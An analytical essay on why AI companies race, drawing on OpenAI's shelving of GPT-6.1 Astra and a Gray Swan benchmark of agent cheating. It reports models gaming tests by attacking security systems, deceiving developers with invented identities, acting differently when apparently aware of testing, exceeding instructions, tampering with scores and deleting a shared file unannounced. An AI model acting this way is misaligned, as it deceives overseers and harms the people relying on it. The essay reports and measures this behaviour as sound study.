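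OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model because of cyber concerns. (Anthropic had restricted Mythos earlier, but that was a decision about release.)

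OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that before the launch, engineers gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59%. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra in early September, first to a limited group and then to paying customers.

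A firm guided by research judgment should behave this way. However, the results came from OpenAI, and simulations soon run by Britain's AI Security Institute were less reassuring. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it invented identities to deceive software developers. The finding is hard to interpret because the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation.

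On 28 September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

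This decision is hard to explain as an attempt to protect an existing product. Jackson reports that Anthropic was selling a model of about equal strength and that some of OpenAI's users promised to switch to it. OpenAI also made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful. A company that hurried whenever its main product was under threat would have released the model, perhaps with a warning label like Bard's.

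OpenAI was in a good position to delay, though. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had been releasing models at "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models in September alone. It kept selling those and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. After several incidents with its agents, another one might also have led to lawsuits or new laws, and the signing of the White House Accord was a day away. These commercial and political reasons for caution would lead to the same decision as concern for the public.

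Some people suspected OpenAI of trying to make its technology sound impressively dangerous. Jackson doubts it, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He worries more that rivals may not show the same restraint. He thinks being behind gives Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business strong incentives to ignore safety concerns, an argument that applies to both old and new companies.

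### Do integrated firms release worse-behaved models?

In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a test of how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the scenarios cover 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with its score, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't tell anyone.

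The table combines Gray Swan's own page with figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
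| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven best models of the 20 that Gray Swan tested, but that doesn't show that integrated firms such as Google release worse-behaved models because they are defending old products. Google made both Neon and Flash, and Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Neon. Google had the same search business to protect in both cases, so that business can't explain the difference. The models' size, their generation and how Google trained them are more likely causes.

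Integrated firms can appear to do better or worse depending on which Gemini model is used in the comparison. The average cheating rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 is 18.6%, more than twice Neon's rate and less than a third of Flash's. Grok 4.7 cheats in half its runs, even though its developer has no older product to defend against chatbots.

Cheating rates are a poor measure of how much a company is racing, because it might rush out a model that rarely cheats or spend a year on one that often does.

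### Other reasons to race

Companies without an old business must have other reasons to hurry, and the four incumbents may share them. Four are especially plausible.

| Reason to race | What it predicts that franchise defence doesn't |
|---|---|
| Need for revenue and investment | Firms hurry before raising money and rush into markets where they have nothing to lose |
| Competition for staff | Firms train stronger models than their products need, especially after losing researchers |
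| Belief that the first to advanced AI gains most | Firms speed up training even when they keep the model to themselves |
| Rivalry with China | Firms react more strongly to a Chinese advance than to an equal American one |

The need for money is strongest at companies that can't pay for training from existing profits. When Altman declared the code red, OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, Goldman reported, while Google could pay for much of its training from Search. If money were the main motive, OpenAI should race harder than Google and slow down once it had plenty of cash. Microsoft's attack on Google with Bing also fits this motive. But investors can also slow a company down if they fear that a dangerous model will lead to lawsuits or bans.

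Researchers often want to work on the strongest models, which takes many chips. According to Goldman, by December 2025 dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers had left for Meta or Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. A firm that fell behind could lose the people it needed to catch up. This would give Meta a reason to train a frontier model even if a weaker one would do for Instagram. Competition for staff can also make a firm more careful, because safety-minded researchers can leave too. Several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

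For a company that believes the first to build advanced AI will gain the most, training is more urgent than release. If AI can help design better AI, a small lead might grow quickly, even before the model is released. OpenAI cites this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement, along with its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" about it. A firm that only wanted to keep its customers would gain little from a model they couldn't use. Heavy spending on models for internal use would therefore suggest that a firm holds this belief, though it might also withhold a model because it is unsafe. Sergey Brin's memo about a final race to artificial general intelligence suggests that the motive exists at Google too.

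Rivalry with China is harder to separate from ordinary competition. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was a Chinese advance, but it also took attention from ChatGPT and offered customers a cheap substitute. Altman's promise to bring releases forward could have been a response to any of these. Rivalry with China can't easily explain the code red, which came after a Google model. An American firm worried mainly about China might welcome a strong model from another American firm.

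Apple trained no frontier model, even though it had a great deal to protect and was losing researchers to Meta, so none of these pressures guarantees that a company will race.

OpenAI had at least four reasons to release GPT-5.2 in December 2025: to keep users from leaving for Gemini, reassure investors, persuade researchers to stay and show progress towards more advanced AI. An executive with any one of these aims might have picked the same week.

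In the memo, Altman postponed work on advertising and autonomous agents to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. This suggests that he mainly wanted to stop existing users from leaving. He would probably have kept working on advertising if OpenAI had mainly needed quick revenue, and he would have been reluctant to delay agents if his main aim had been to reach advanced AI first. The memo covers only a few weeks at one company, and OpenAI later returned to agents. Even so, it is some of the clearest evidence in the industry of a company protecting an existing product, although ChatGPT was only three years old at the time.
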